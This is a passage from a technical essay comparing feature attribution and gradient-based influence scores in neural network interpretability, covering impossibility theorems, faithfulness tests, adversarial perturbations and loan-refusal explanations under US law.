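Step 2 requires the scores to vary continuously with the parameters, a condition the paper doesn't mention. Without continuity, one could encode D + 1 numbers in D numbers by interleaving their digits, though the resulting map would be hard to read.

When attribution uses a baseline, the same argument applies to the input's region and the baseline's region together, and the missing information is the difference between the two regions' constants. The conflict therefore disappears if the network has no biases, or if the input and the baseline lie in the same region. In the first case, multiplying the gradient by the input gives the output. In the second, multiplying it by the distance from the baseline gives the change in output. One score then serves both purposes, but Srinivas and Fleuret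 rightly call these corner cases.

They also give an example in which integrated gradients reverses its ranking. The function is x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is (0, 0).

| Input | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

Srinivas and Fleuret find the attributions at the first two inputs counter-intuitive, because the output responds more to x₁ than to x₂ at all three inputs. The attributions are counter-intuitive only if read as influences. From (0, 0) to (1, 1) the output rises by 4, and x₂ contributes 3 of that. By (1.5, 1.5) the output has risen by only 2 more, so x₂'s total contribution is still larger than x₁'s. An attribution should include the contributions from the first part of the path.

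### Adding the biases

Their solution is to score the biases as well. One can treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The network then has no biases left, so gradient times input adds up to the output:

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ

The full-gradient representation consists of the gradient for the inputs and the products bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ for the biases. Both parts are constant within a region, and together with x they give the exact output. In the levelling-off function from earlier, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the two 1s are biases. At x = 0.5, the input's term is 0.5 and the biases' terms are 1 and −1, which add up to 0.5, the output. At x = 2, the gradient for the input is 0, and the bias outside the ReLU accounts for the whole output of 1.

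This meets both conditions, but it uses two kinds of score. The inputs are given influences, and the biases are given contributions in units of output. It also doesn't give everyone what they want from an attribution. Someone who asks how much x contributed at x = 2 is told, correctly, that a constant inside the network accounts for the output, but they learn little about x.

Srinivas and Fleuret draw the result as a picture by combining gradient times input with the bias terms of the convolutional layers, after taking absolute values and rescaling. They acknowledge that this map, called FullGrad, can't satisfy both conditions because it again has one score per pixel. FullGrad did better than the gradient and integrated gradients on two image tests. One removed the least important pixels and checked that the output barely changed, and the other removed the most important pixels and retrained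 the network. FullGrad did poorly at choosing which pixels to delete to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, where the sign of a score matters. Keeping the signs improved results on that task but worsened them on the other two.

### What one can infer from an attribution

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) address the more practical question of what a user can infer from a feature's attribution about how the output would respond to a change in that feature. Their answer covers every method that is both complete and linear.

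- Completeness has its usual meaning, except that the baseline can also be a whole distribution, such as the training data. The scores then add up to f(x) minus the average output over that distribution.
- A linear method treats separate effects separately. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

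Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, a popular method that computes Shapley values by replacing features with values from other records.

The theorem also requires a sufficiently rich class of models. This condition is defined for a given input, a feature and a neighbourhood that extends δ on either side of the feature's value. For each behaviour that the user wants to tell apart, the class must contain the models that follow that behaviour inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition for any piecewise-linear behaviour, but linear models don't. Some of the baseline must also lie outside the neighbourhood.

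Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, there is a model that has both. For example, suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0, the neighbourhood runs from 0.9 to 1.1, and we want an attribution of −3.

1. Let the output rise with slope 1 through the neighbourhood, so that it equals 1 at the input.
2. Set the output at the baseline to 4, and connect the two parts with a straight line from 4 down to 0.9.
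3. The attribution is 1 − 4 = −3, although raising x from 1 raises the output.
4. Now build another model whose output falls with slope −1 through the neighbourhood, again equals 1 at the input, and again starts from 4 at the baseline. Its attribution is also −3.

A user who knows only the −3 can't tell which model they have. The proof for many features uses sums of such functions, and by linearity each feature has the same score in the sum as it has in its own function.

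This is also the basis for the claim that attributions can be no better than random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who tests one hypothesis about the model, for instance that the output rises with the feature, against another, for instance that it falls. The user sees only the attributions. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is the value for the worst model in the class. They prove that

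specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets ½ + ½ = 1, and one who always rejects gets 0 + 1 = 1. "No better than random guessing" therefore means that no way of reading the attributions guarantees a better result than ignoring them. This doesn't imply that attributions mislead half the time on the networks people train in practice.

### Recourse and spurious features

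Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two tasks. The first is recourse, where someone wants to know which change would improve a model's decision about them. The paper uses an easy version, in which the user must tell whether the average output is higher over the range just above the feature's present value or the range just below it. In the second task, the user wants to know whether the model relies on a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The user must distinguish a model whose output doesn't change at all within the range from one whose output changes by at least some amount ε.

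The limit of 1 applies to both tasks. A positive attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that raising the feature will raise the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the feature. The paper cites a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. That example fits the theorem only loosely, because the theorem covers features that vary over a range, whereas a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't.

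Since the theorem concerns the worst model, Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average. They take models of the form a·xⁿ − x at the input 1 and draw the coefficient a from a standard normal distribution. They report that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of the models. However, their proof assumes that the baseline has a mean of zero, and the stated result omits this condition. With n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.8, which satisfies the stated condition, the signs differ for only about 2% of models. When the baseline is close to the input, the attribution is roughly the slope times the distance between them, so it usually has the same sign as the slope.

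### The experiments

Worst cases may be rare in practice, so the experiments matter as much as the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables of records on wine, credit approval, chess endings, *E. coli* proteins and the age of abalone. The other three were image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The classifiers were between 80% and 100% accurate.

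For each network, they explained 20 test examples with SHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around the input. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output at 20 points. For recourse, they checked whether the output was higher on average when the feature was above its present value or below it. For spurious features, they checked whether the output varied more than it did in 80% of a set of comparison cases. They then tried 40 thresholds for turning a score into a decision and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

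SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with one that set every feature to its minimum, but both were often near chance. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than chance on tables of records, but every method was close to chance on images. The authors suspect that networks trained on tables are simple enough for a gradient to remain accurate some way from the input. The results were similar when they varied the size of the neighbourhood between 1% and 50% of the feature's range.

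The results suggest that the theorem matters for more than strange functions. But both tasks test influence, since they concern what happens when a feature changes. No experiment tested how much a feature had contributed, and the gradient would probably do badly at that. The image results are also weaker evidence than those from the tables, because they rest on ten sampled pixels per image, and changing one pixel rarely changes an image classifier's output much.

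### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that a user with a definite question should often skip the scores and run the model. To find out whether a feature matters within a range of width δ, one can pick n values at random in that range and see whether the output moves. This never mistakes an irrelevant feature for a relevant one. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, they give the probability of detecting a change of size ε as

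1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

In the paper's example, L is 1 and the user wants to detect a 1% change in output within a 5% change in the feature, so 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4. For a single feature, five runs of the model give a detection rate above 90%. For ten features varied together, the paper's estimate rises to roughly 20,000 runs, because 0.4 becomes 0.4¹⁰.

Even that estimate is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the output changes somewhere in the interior of the range. If it changes only in a corner, where all ten features are near their limits, the region to be found is 2¹⁰ times smaller and the number of runs rises to about 22 million. Direct queries therefore work very well for checking one feature but poorly for searching many at once, so a quick score may still be useful for deciding which features to check.

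### Does the gradient escape?

The theorem doesn't rule out every use of attributions to predict a response, because it doesn't cover linear models or features with only a few possible values. Bilodeau and colleagues also leave for future work the version of SHAP that fills in missing features using their correlations with the known ones. They note that limiting how fast the output can change does not by itself solve the problem for complete and linear methods.

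They prove a more favourable result for the gradient. If the neighbourhood is small enough, the gradient perfectly separates models whose output barely changes from models whose output changes at least twice as much. Complete and linear methods fail at this task when the neighbourhood is small and part of the baseline lies outside it, so the comparison appears to clearly favour influence.

But the proof uses each model's derivative to set the size of the neighbourhood, so the size varies between models. If we fix the neighbourhood in advance, the argument against attributions also applies to the gradient. For example, a model that is constant throughout the neighbourhood and a model that is flat at the input but starts to climb steeply halfway to the edge both have a gradient of zero at the input. In a ReLU network, the gradient is exact within the linear region around the input, but it doesn't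 show how far that region extends.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the user still considers possible, and they measure complexity by how well the functions in the set can fit random labels. If the user knows only that the function is bounded and differentiable, the gradient is not informative, because one can give a function any gradient at the input by bending it in a tiny area around that input, without changing its value at any other point in a sample. SHAP is not informative over decision trees in general.

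Further assumptions restore some information to both scores. Günther and colleagues show that gradients become informative when the function has low gradients and low curvature, and that SHAP becomes informative when the trees are shallow. An explanation can also become informative if its provider vouches that it holds across a whole neighbourhood. A limit on curvature usually helps the gradient more than it helps an attribution. The gradient predicts the effect of a step of size t to within K·t²/2, where K is the curvature limit from before. When an attribution is used to estimate the slope, its error depends instead on the distance to the baseline, which is usually much longer than the step.

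### Later responses

Some later work accepts the theorem and drops one or both of its premises. *Prospector Heads* (2024) introduces a method designed to be neither complete nor linear, and cites the theorem as a reason. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness as too restrictive but keeps linearity, and builds its attributions up from very simple functions. The theorem doesn't apply to a method that isn't complete, but the method's scores may still be a poor guide to what happens when a feature changes.

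Deng and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion in their survey. They recommend methods based on the Shapley value, report that integrated gradients also passes their tests of how a method divides up effects, and fault gradients for ignoring features whose effect has levelled off. They cite neither of the two impossibility results. Their tests concern how to share out the output, while Bilodeau and colleagues' tasks concern how the output would change. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks, since a method can be good at the first and useless for the second.

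*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns a different problem, despite its title. It starts from the fact that several models can fit the same data about equally well and still rank correlated features differently. In that paper, "complete" describes a ranking of the features, not scores that add up to the output.

### Different or complementary?

These results firmly support the claim that attribution and influence are different, but they support calling them complementary only in a weak sense. In the opening example, attribution alone can't distinguish f from g, and slope alone can't distinguish f from h, but together they distinguish all three.

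Even together, the attribution and the gradient aren't enough for the tasks that Bilodeau and colleagues studied. Suppose one model's output rises steadily through the neighbourhood, while another's has the same slope at the input but turns sharply downwards just above it. We can use the construction above to give both models an attribution of −3. Both models then have the same attribution and gradient, but a 10% increase in the feature would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

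Both kinds of score can also mislead someone looking for features associated with the outcome. Suppose one sensor measures the quantity we want to predict plus some noise, and another measures only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls a feature like the second reading a suppressor variable, and notes that gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP all give such features non-zero scores. These scores correctly reflect that the model uses the second reading, even though that reading is not itself associated with the outcome.

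The case that the two scores are complementary would be stronger if a test showed that people do some task better with both scores than with either one alone. Neither Srinivas and Fleuret nor Bilodeau and colleagues ran such a test.

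## Which of the two do tests of explanations favour?

Tests favour whichever score matches the change the test makes to the input. Most tests remove features, for example by blanking out pixels. Attributions usually do better in these tests because removal is a large change towards a baseline. When the change is very small, the gradient predicts its effect best. Better results in one kind of test are therefore weak evidence that a score is better in general.

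Researchers call these faithfulness tests because they check an explanation against the network's behaviour rather than against what people find convincing. The usual procedure is to change the input, measure how much the output changes, and compare this with the change expected from the scores.

### Removing regions of an image

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced a removal test called region perturbation. It measures the quality of a heatmap, a picture that shows each pixel's score as a colour:

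1. Divide the photograph into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and rank the squares by their heatmap scores.
2. Replace every pixel in the top square with a random value, and record the network's score for the class it originally predicted.
3. Do the same to the next square, keeping the earlier changes, until 100 squares are gone. This is about 16% of the photograph.
4. Average the drop in the class score over all the steps.

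If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the photograph after k replacements and L is the number of replacements, the result is

average drop = (1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 0 to L

A good heatmap ranks the important squares first, so removing squares in that order makes the class score fall early and the average drop large. Samek and colleagues used 5,040 photographs from each of three collections and repeated the random replacements ten times. As a control, they also removed squares in random order.

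The test compared an influence, the size of the gradient at each pixel, with an attribution, layer-wise relevance propagation. It also included deconvolution, an older method that runs the network's operations backwards and has no clear relation to the output. Relevance propagation gave the largest average drop on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. Two of the collections, SUN397 and MIT Places, contain scenes. Removing squares in order of gradient did worse than removing them at random on SUN397, but clearly better on MIT Places, at least for the first squares.

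The same network, trained on photographs from MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 photographs lie outside the range of its training inputs, so the gradient there reflects arbitrary local variation. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

They also argue that the test doesn't artificially benefit relevance propagation, since it doesn't assume that scores add up to the output. That is true, but the test suits attributions for another reason. Suppose the network is linear, with weight wᵢ on pixel i, and the random replacement values have an average of m. Replacing pixel i then lowers the output by an average of

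wᵢ · (xᵢ − m)

In a linear model, replacing a pixel changes the output on average by the gradient multiplied by the pixel's distance from mid-grey, which is an attribution with a grey baseline. Replacing a mid-grey pixel therefore changes nothing on average, even if that pixel has the largest weight. So the gradient gives the wrong order for this test even in a linear model, where it is exact everywhere.

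The gradient was also at a disadvantage because Samek and colleagues combined the derivatives for a pixel's three colours into a single size, which discards their signs. Relevance propagation kept the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it, which may explain part of the gap between the two methods. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that gradients address a "slightly different problem".

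### Removing one feature or many

Even among attribution methods, the best one depends on how much of the input the test removes. Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels one at a time from a handwritten digit, in order of attribution score. At first the output changed faster when they followed the scores from ablation, which they call occlusion. After about 20 pixels, it had changed more when they followed integrated gradients.

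This can happen, for example, with the function f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so ablation gives both features a score of 0. These scores are right for removing one feature but wrong for removing both, which lowers the output to 0. Integrated gradients gives each feature ½, which is wrong for removing one feature, but the scores correctly add up to the drop of 1 from removing both.

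Ancona and colleagues turned this observation into a property called Sensitivity-n. (Despite the name, it is a requirement on attributions.) A method satisfies it if, for every set S of n features,

sum of aᵢ over the features in S = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to zero)

This is completeness with a baseline of zero when n is the total number of features, and the definition of the ablation score when n is 1.

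No set of scores can satisfy the property for every n if the features interact. The case n = 1 fixes each score as the drop in output from removing that feature alone. The property then holds for larger n only if removing several features together lowers the output by the sum of their separate drops.

Ancona and colleagues give linearity as the condition, which is required for all the methods they compare to pass together, but some methods can pass under a weaker condition. The function x₁² + x₂² is not linear but has no interactions. Ablation and integrated gradients both give x₁² and x₂² and pass for every n, while gradient times input gives twice those amounts and fails.

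Since exact success is rare, they measured how close each method came. For each set size n, up to about 80% of the features, they drew 100 random sets and correlated the sum of each set's scores with the actual change in output. They averaged the results over 1,000 inputs per dataset. The networks classified handwritten digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, ImageNet photographs and film reviews.

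Ablation did best for sets of a few features, and its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. For larger sets, Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or relevance propagation. One shallow network for film reviews was so close to linear that all the methods agreed and had almost perfect correlations for nearly every set size.

These results fit the formulas. Ablation averages the gradient as one feature moves to zero and the others stay fixed, while integrated gradients averages it as all the features move together. Each method does well when the test changes the input the same way the method does. The experiment did not include the plain gradient, so it compared attributions only with one another.

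### Choosing the change first

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, approached the problem from the other side. They let the analyst choose the changes that matter and then worked out which scores predict them best. Let I be a list of the amounts subtracted from each feature, and let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be the scores. Then

infidelity = average over I of ( Σᵢ Iᵢ · φᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

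The sum is the drop in output that the scores predict, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better. Because the formula multiplies each score by a change in the input, the scores are in units of output per unit of input, like influences. Multiplying them by the distance from the baseline turns them into attributions.

With one feature and one step size, the best score is the actual drop divided by the step. The function from the first section that levels off, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), gives the following values at x = 2:

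| Step down from x = 2 | Drop in output | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | ⅓ |
| 2 | 1 | ½ |

For a step of 0.1, the best score is the gradient. For a step of 2, which reaches the baseline, the best score is the average slope of ½, and multiplying it by the distance gives the attribution of 1. For a step of 1.5, neither score works well. The gradient predicts no drop, and the average slope predicts a drop of 0.75.

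Yeh and colleagues prove similar results for many features:

- If the test changes one feature by a tiny amount, the best score is the gradient.
- If it sets one feature at a time to zero, the best score is the ablation score, once multiplied by the feature's value.
- If it sets random groups of features to zero, with a particular probability for each group size, the best score is the Shapley value, again after multiplication.
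- If it moves every feature to the baseline at once, the best scores are any that satisfy completeness after multiplication by the distance.

For other changes, the best scores are a weighted average of gradients along the lines between the input and its changed versions.

When the only change tested is a move to the baseline, a method that credits the whole difference in output to one arbitrary feature has an infidelity of zero, just as integrated gradients does. Testing how a method divides the credit among features therefore requires a variety of changes to the input.

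Infidelity also doesn't specify which changes to test. Yeh and colleagues argue that removing scattered pixels from a photograph may mean little, because the surrounding pixels still carry most of the information. They suggest removing square patches instead. Choosing between these requires a judgement about images and about what the user wants to know, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

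### Tests with known answers

Researchers can also test scores on generated data in which the effect of each feature is known. Mamalakis and colleagues did this for climate data, and Koenen and Wright did it for tables of records. In one set of Koenen and Wright's simulations, each of 12 features added its own term to the outcome, and they trained networks on 200 versions of the data. For each feature, they correlated a method's scores across 1,000 test records with the feature's true contributions.

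Shapley-based methods did well, and so did integrated gradients and DeepLIFT when the average record was the baseline. The correlations for the gradient and SmoothGrad were scattered around zero for continuous features and strongly negative for binary features.

The poor result for linear effects follows from how the test works. A feature's contribution varies from record to record while its correct gradient stays the same, as in Koenen and Wright's example in the first section, so any correlation between the two comes from imperfections in the trained network. Koenen and Wright object when other researchers use gradients as the correct answer for methods that measure contributions, but the same objection applies to using contributions as the correct answer for gradients.

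They also tested whether the absolute scores for each record could identify which ten of 20 features affected the outcome. For linear effects and categorical features, the gradient separated these ten from the rest almost perfectly, even in networks trained on little data. Attributions with a single baseline did noticeably worse. If a record's value for a feature is close to the baseline, the attribution is close to zero however strongly the network depends on the feature. The gradient of a linear effect is the same for every record.

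Shapley-based methods, which average over many baselines, were the most reliable attributions in this test. They beat the gradient only when effects were non-linear and the networks had plenty of training data. So someone who wants to know whether a feature matters at all has reason to consider either kind of score, but also to be wary of an attribution with one baseline.

Koenen and Wright conclude that attribution methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines, rather than because some give much better explanations than others. In their simulations, changing the baseline mostly shifts a feature's scores by a constant. This leaves the correlation across records unchanged but can reorder the features within a record. On COMPAS, a real dataset, they likewise found high correlations between attribution methods but disagreement about which features ranked highest.

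The simulations used artificial data with no interactions and no correlated features. When features interact, integrated gradients and the Shapley value can give different attributions even with the same baseline, as they do for min(x₁, x₂) in the first section. The simulations may therefore exaggerate how much of the difference between methods is due to baselines.

### Sensitivity and saliency in text

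A small change to the input is harder to define for text. A network represents each word as a vector of numbers, called an embedding. We can compute the effect of moving this vector slightly, but the new vector usually won't correspond to any word.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, recommend separating sensitivity from saliency. Sensitivity is how much a change in the input changes the output, and saliency is the marginal effect of each word on the prediction. These are influence and attribution under other names. (The names can confuse, because the saliency maps used for images show the gradient.) For a word with embedding e and gradient g, the simplest versions are

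sensitivity = length of g

saliency = g · e

The dot product g · e is gradient times input, summed over the numbers in the embedding. Bastings and Filippova also count integrated gradients as a measure of saliency. They distinguish saliency from sensitivity because a network can be sensitive at some position in a sentence, but whether the word there mattered depends on its actual embedding.

Their paper reports no experiment, but the mathematics supports them. Replacing e with another embedding e′ changes the output by approximately g · (e′ − e). The length of g gives the largest effect that a small step of a given length could have in any direction. The dot product g · e estimates the drop in output from replacing the embedding with zeros. If e is nearly at right angles to g, a word can have high sensitivity and almost no saliency.

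Bastings and Filippova mainly criticise the common practice of explaining text models with attention weights, which show how heavily a network draws on each position when it combines information. They argue that these weights describe only one step of the computation, and that by then the representation of one word may already contain information about others. For a developer who wants to know which words mattered to a prediction, they recommend methods designed for that purpose. They also ask researchers to state who an explanation is for and what it should achieve, advice that applies equally to the choice between the two scores.

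### Very small changes

Adversarial perturbations, the tiny alterations that disrupt a network's answer, are the clearest use of influence. Suppose an attacker wants to raise f and may change each pixel by at most ε. For a small change δ,

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The sum is largest when each δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as its derivative. The output then rises by about ε · Σᵢ |∂f/∂xᵢ|. If the attacker limits the overall length of δ instead of the change to each pixel, the best direction is that of the gradient.

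Many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. If the derivatives have an average size of 0.01, changing every number by 0.01 in the right direction raises the output by about 15, though each change contributes only about 0.0001. This estimate becomes less accurate as the step grows, so an attacker can take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

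An attribution would be a poor guide here. With a black baseline, gradient times input and integrated gradients both give a black pixel a score of zero, even though brightening it might change the output a lot. For other pixels, the impossibility theorems in the previous section show that the sign of an attribution needn't match the direction the output would move.

Samek and colleagues found gradients worse than random order on SUN397, but they point out that this doesn't conflict with how effective gradients are for attacks. An attack changes the whole image at once in one carefully chosen direction, while region perturbation overwrites a few squares with arbitrary values. The gradient gives the best direction for a small coordinated change but doesn't show which squares, if overwritten, would most weaken the network's prediction.

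### Helping people find a classifier's failures

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used influence to help people search for a classifier's failures. They trained the classifier to reject story continuations in which a character is injured. Contractors then tried to write continuations that clearly described an injury but that the classifier rated as safe. The researchers added these failures to the training data (adversarial training).

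To speed up the search, they built a tool that highlighted the tokens (words or parts of words) most likely to affect the classifier's output. It scored each token by the magnitude of the gradient with respect to the token's embedding, which is an influence. This suits the task because the contractors needed to know where an edit would change the classifier's score, not which words had produced the current score.

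The table gives the average time that contractors took to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tool reduced search time by about 35% for the first classifier and 41% for the second. It is unclear how much of this came from the highlighting. When a contractor clicked on a token, the tool also listed possible replacements, sorted by how much each reduced the classifier's score. That list helped contractors more directly than the highlighting did, and it may account for most of the gain.

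Ziegler and colleagues report no times for highlighting alone and did not try highlighting tokens by attribution, though they suggest comparing the parts of the tool in future work. Their experiment is a sensible use of influence, but it doesn't show that influence works better than attribution for this purpose. The classifier had only 304 million parameters, so the times may not hold for today's much larger language models.

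### Inputs that never occur

A common objection to removal tests is that they produce unnatural inputs. A photograph with squares of random noise is unlike anything in the network's training data. Bastings and Filippova note that the output may then fall because the input is strange, rather than because an important feature is missing.

The objection applies to the scores as well as the tests. Leino and colleagues had already raised it against integrated gradients, and it also applies to the Shapley value, which combines features from different records. Even the gradient measures the effect of changing one feature while holding the others fixed, which may never happen.

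*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, a July 2026 preprint, tests this on three simple forecasting models. Each model forecasts the third value in a series from the first two, x₁ and x₂. β, γ and δ are non-zero constants.

- Model A forecasts β·x₂ and ignores x₁.
- Model B forecasts β·x₂ + γ·x₁, so it uses both values.
- Model C forecasts β·x₂ + γ·(x₂ − δ·x₁). In its data, x₂ always equals δ·x₁, so the bracket is always zero and the forecasts are the same as model A's.

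According to the preprint, a correct method gives x₁ a score of zero in models A and C and a non-zero score in model B. These are some of the scores it reports for x₁:

| Method | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
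| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. The gradient and the two attributions succeed and fail on the same models, so the test gives no reason to prefer one kind of score to the other. All three fail on model C because its output changes with x₁ when x₂ stays fixed, at a rate of −γδ. Integrated gradients would still fail with a more natural path. With a baseline of (0, 0), every point on the path satisfies x₂ = δ·x₁, but the partial derivative with respect to x₁ is still −γδ.

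FIT, WinIT and Dynamask were designed for time series and are meant to keep altered inputs realistic. FIT and WinIT replace a removed value with one that is plausible given the other values, and Dynamask uses a smoothed version of the series. All three avoid the error on model C, but FIT and WinIT also miss the real effect in model B, and Dynamask barely detects it. A method that always returned zero would do as well as FIT and WinIT on these two models. The preprint calls these methods the most promising starting point, but that is more favourable than these results justify.

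Some of its theory is also too broad. The claim that SHAP credits x₁ in a model like A holds only for the version of SHAP that fills in missing features using their correlations with the known ones, but it is stated for every version. KernelSHAP's score for model A, for example, is 0.00.

The preprint's criterion requires a score of zero for any input that adds no information once the others are known. In model C's data, x₁ determines x₂ exactly, so x₂ adds no information either. Both inputs would therefore score zero, even though the forecast varies with them.

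Whether the non-zero score for model C is a mistake depends on what the score is used for. It is misleading as a summary of how the forecasts vary in ordinary data. But if a faulty sensor or an attacker changed x₁ alone, model C's forecast would move and model A's would not. The gradient correctly shows this difference, while a score computed only on realistic inputs would hide it. Adversarial attacks often depend on this kind of sensitivity.

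Retraining partly answers the objection about removal tests. Hooker and colleagues proposed a method called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019. The researcher deletes the highest-scoring features from all the training and test examples, trains a new network on the altered data, and measures how far its accuracy falls. The new network was trained on blanked-out inputs, so their unfamiliarity no longer explains the fall. Srinivas and Fleuret's retraining test of FullGrad used the same idea.

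However, retraining changes what the test measures, because the scores describe the original network rather than the retrained one. Suppose two features are always equal and the original network uses only the first. A correct explanation gives all the credit to that feature. When the researcher deletes it and retrains, the new network can use the second feature and lose no accuracy, so the correct explanation appears to have failed. ROAR therefore tests whether the high-scoring features contain information that the other features lack, which may differ from what the original network relied on. ROAR still removes features completely, so it cannot test how well a gradient predicts the effect of a small change.

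## Which serves a person affected by a model's decision?

Attribution helps a person understand why a model turned them down, because it compares them with other people and shows which of their characteristics lowered their score. Someone who wants a better answer next time needs to know about influence, or how the output would respond to a change. But the changes people make are often large, and the gradient at their present values can predict the effects of large changes poorly. To find recourse, they need to know the effect of a specific change they could make.

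### One refused loan

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three factors and approves anyone with at least 100 points:

- Credit history: 3 points for each year since the applicant first borrowed.
- Income: 1 point for each $1,000 a year.
- Credit card balance: 60 points if the balance is below 50% of the card's limit, 40 points if it is between 50% and 70%, and 20 points if it is higher.

An applicant has two years of credit history, an income of $40,000 and a card balance at 60% of the limit. She scores 6 + 40 + 40 = 86, so the lender refuses her. The table compares her with applicants who scored exactly 100 and shows what she could change in six months.

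| Factor | Her points | Average points of those who scored 100 | Attribution | Influence | Change within six months | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 6 | 24 | −18 | 3 per year | Wait six months | 1.5 |
| Income | 40 | 42 | −2 | 1 per $1,000 | Earn $3,000 more | 3 |
| Card balance | 40 | 34 | +6 | 0 | Reduce it to 45% of the limit | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 100 | −14 | | | |

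Attribution gives the applicant's short credit history as the main reason for the refusal. It lowered her score by 18 points, more than the shortfall of 14. Yet she would have to wait four years and eight months to pass on credit history alone, or earn $14,000 more to pass on income alone. Paying down her card would take her to 106 points. Her card balance was the only factor in her favour in this comparison, so a list of reasons for the refusal would leave it out.

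She wouldn't learn from the gradient that the card matters either. The card's influence is zero at her present balance, because a small change leaves her in the same band. Credit history has the largest influence, at 3 points per year, but only because we measured it in years, and in months it would be 0.25. To compare the factors, we have to choose a feasible change for each one and, where the score isn't linear, run the model again at the new values.

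The attributions also depend on the comparison group. Suppose all applicants average 21 points for credit history, 58 for income and 45 for card balance. Against this group, her attributions are −15, −18 and −5. Income is now the main reason, and the card balance counts slightly against her. The change that would reverse the refusal stays the same.

Attribution is more useful to her if the lender has made a mistake. If the lender overlooked an old account and her credit history is really eight years long, the attribution points her to her credit history, and correcting it takes her to 104 points. But attribution can also lead her to miss an error. If her card balance was really 45% of the limit, correcting that would reverse the refusal too, but the comparison with applicants who just passed gives her no reason to check the balance.

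The surest way to find such errors is to see all the data. Under a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

### Reasons for refusal in American law

In the United States, lenders must give refused applicants the specific reasons for the decision or tell them they have a right to those reasons. The duty comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

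The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable ways for lenders that use a scoring system to select the reasons. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants. These are the two comparisons in the loan example.

Both methods are attributions. When the total score is a sum of separate factor scores, the applicant's score for a factor minus the group's average is that factor's Shapley value, with the group as the baseline. Two lenders with the same model could therefore refuse the same applicant, give different main reasons and both comply, if they compare the applicant with different groups.

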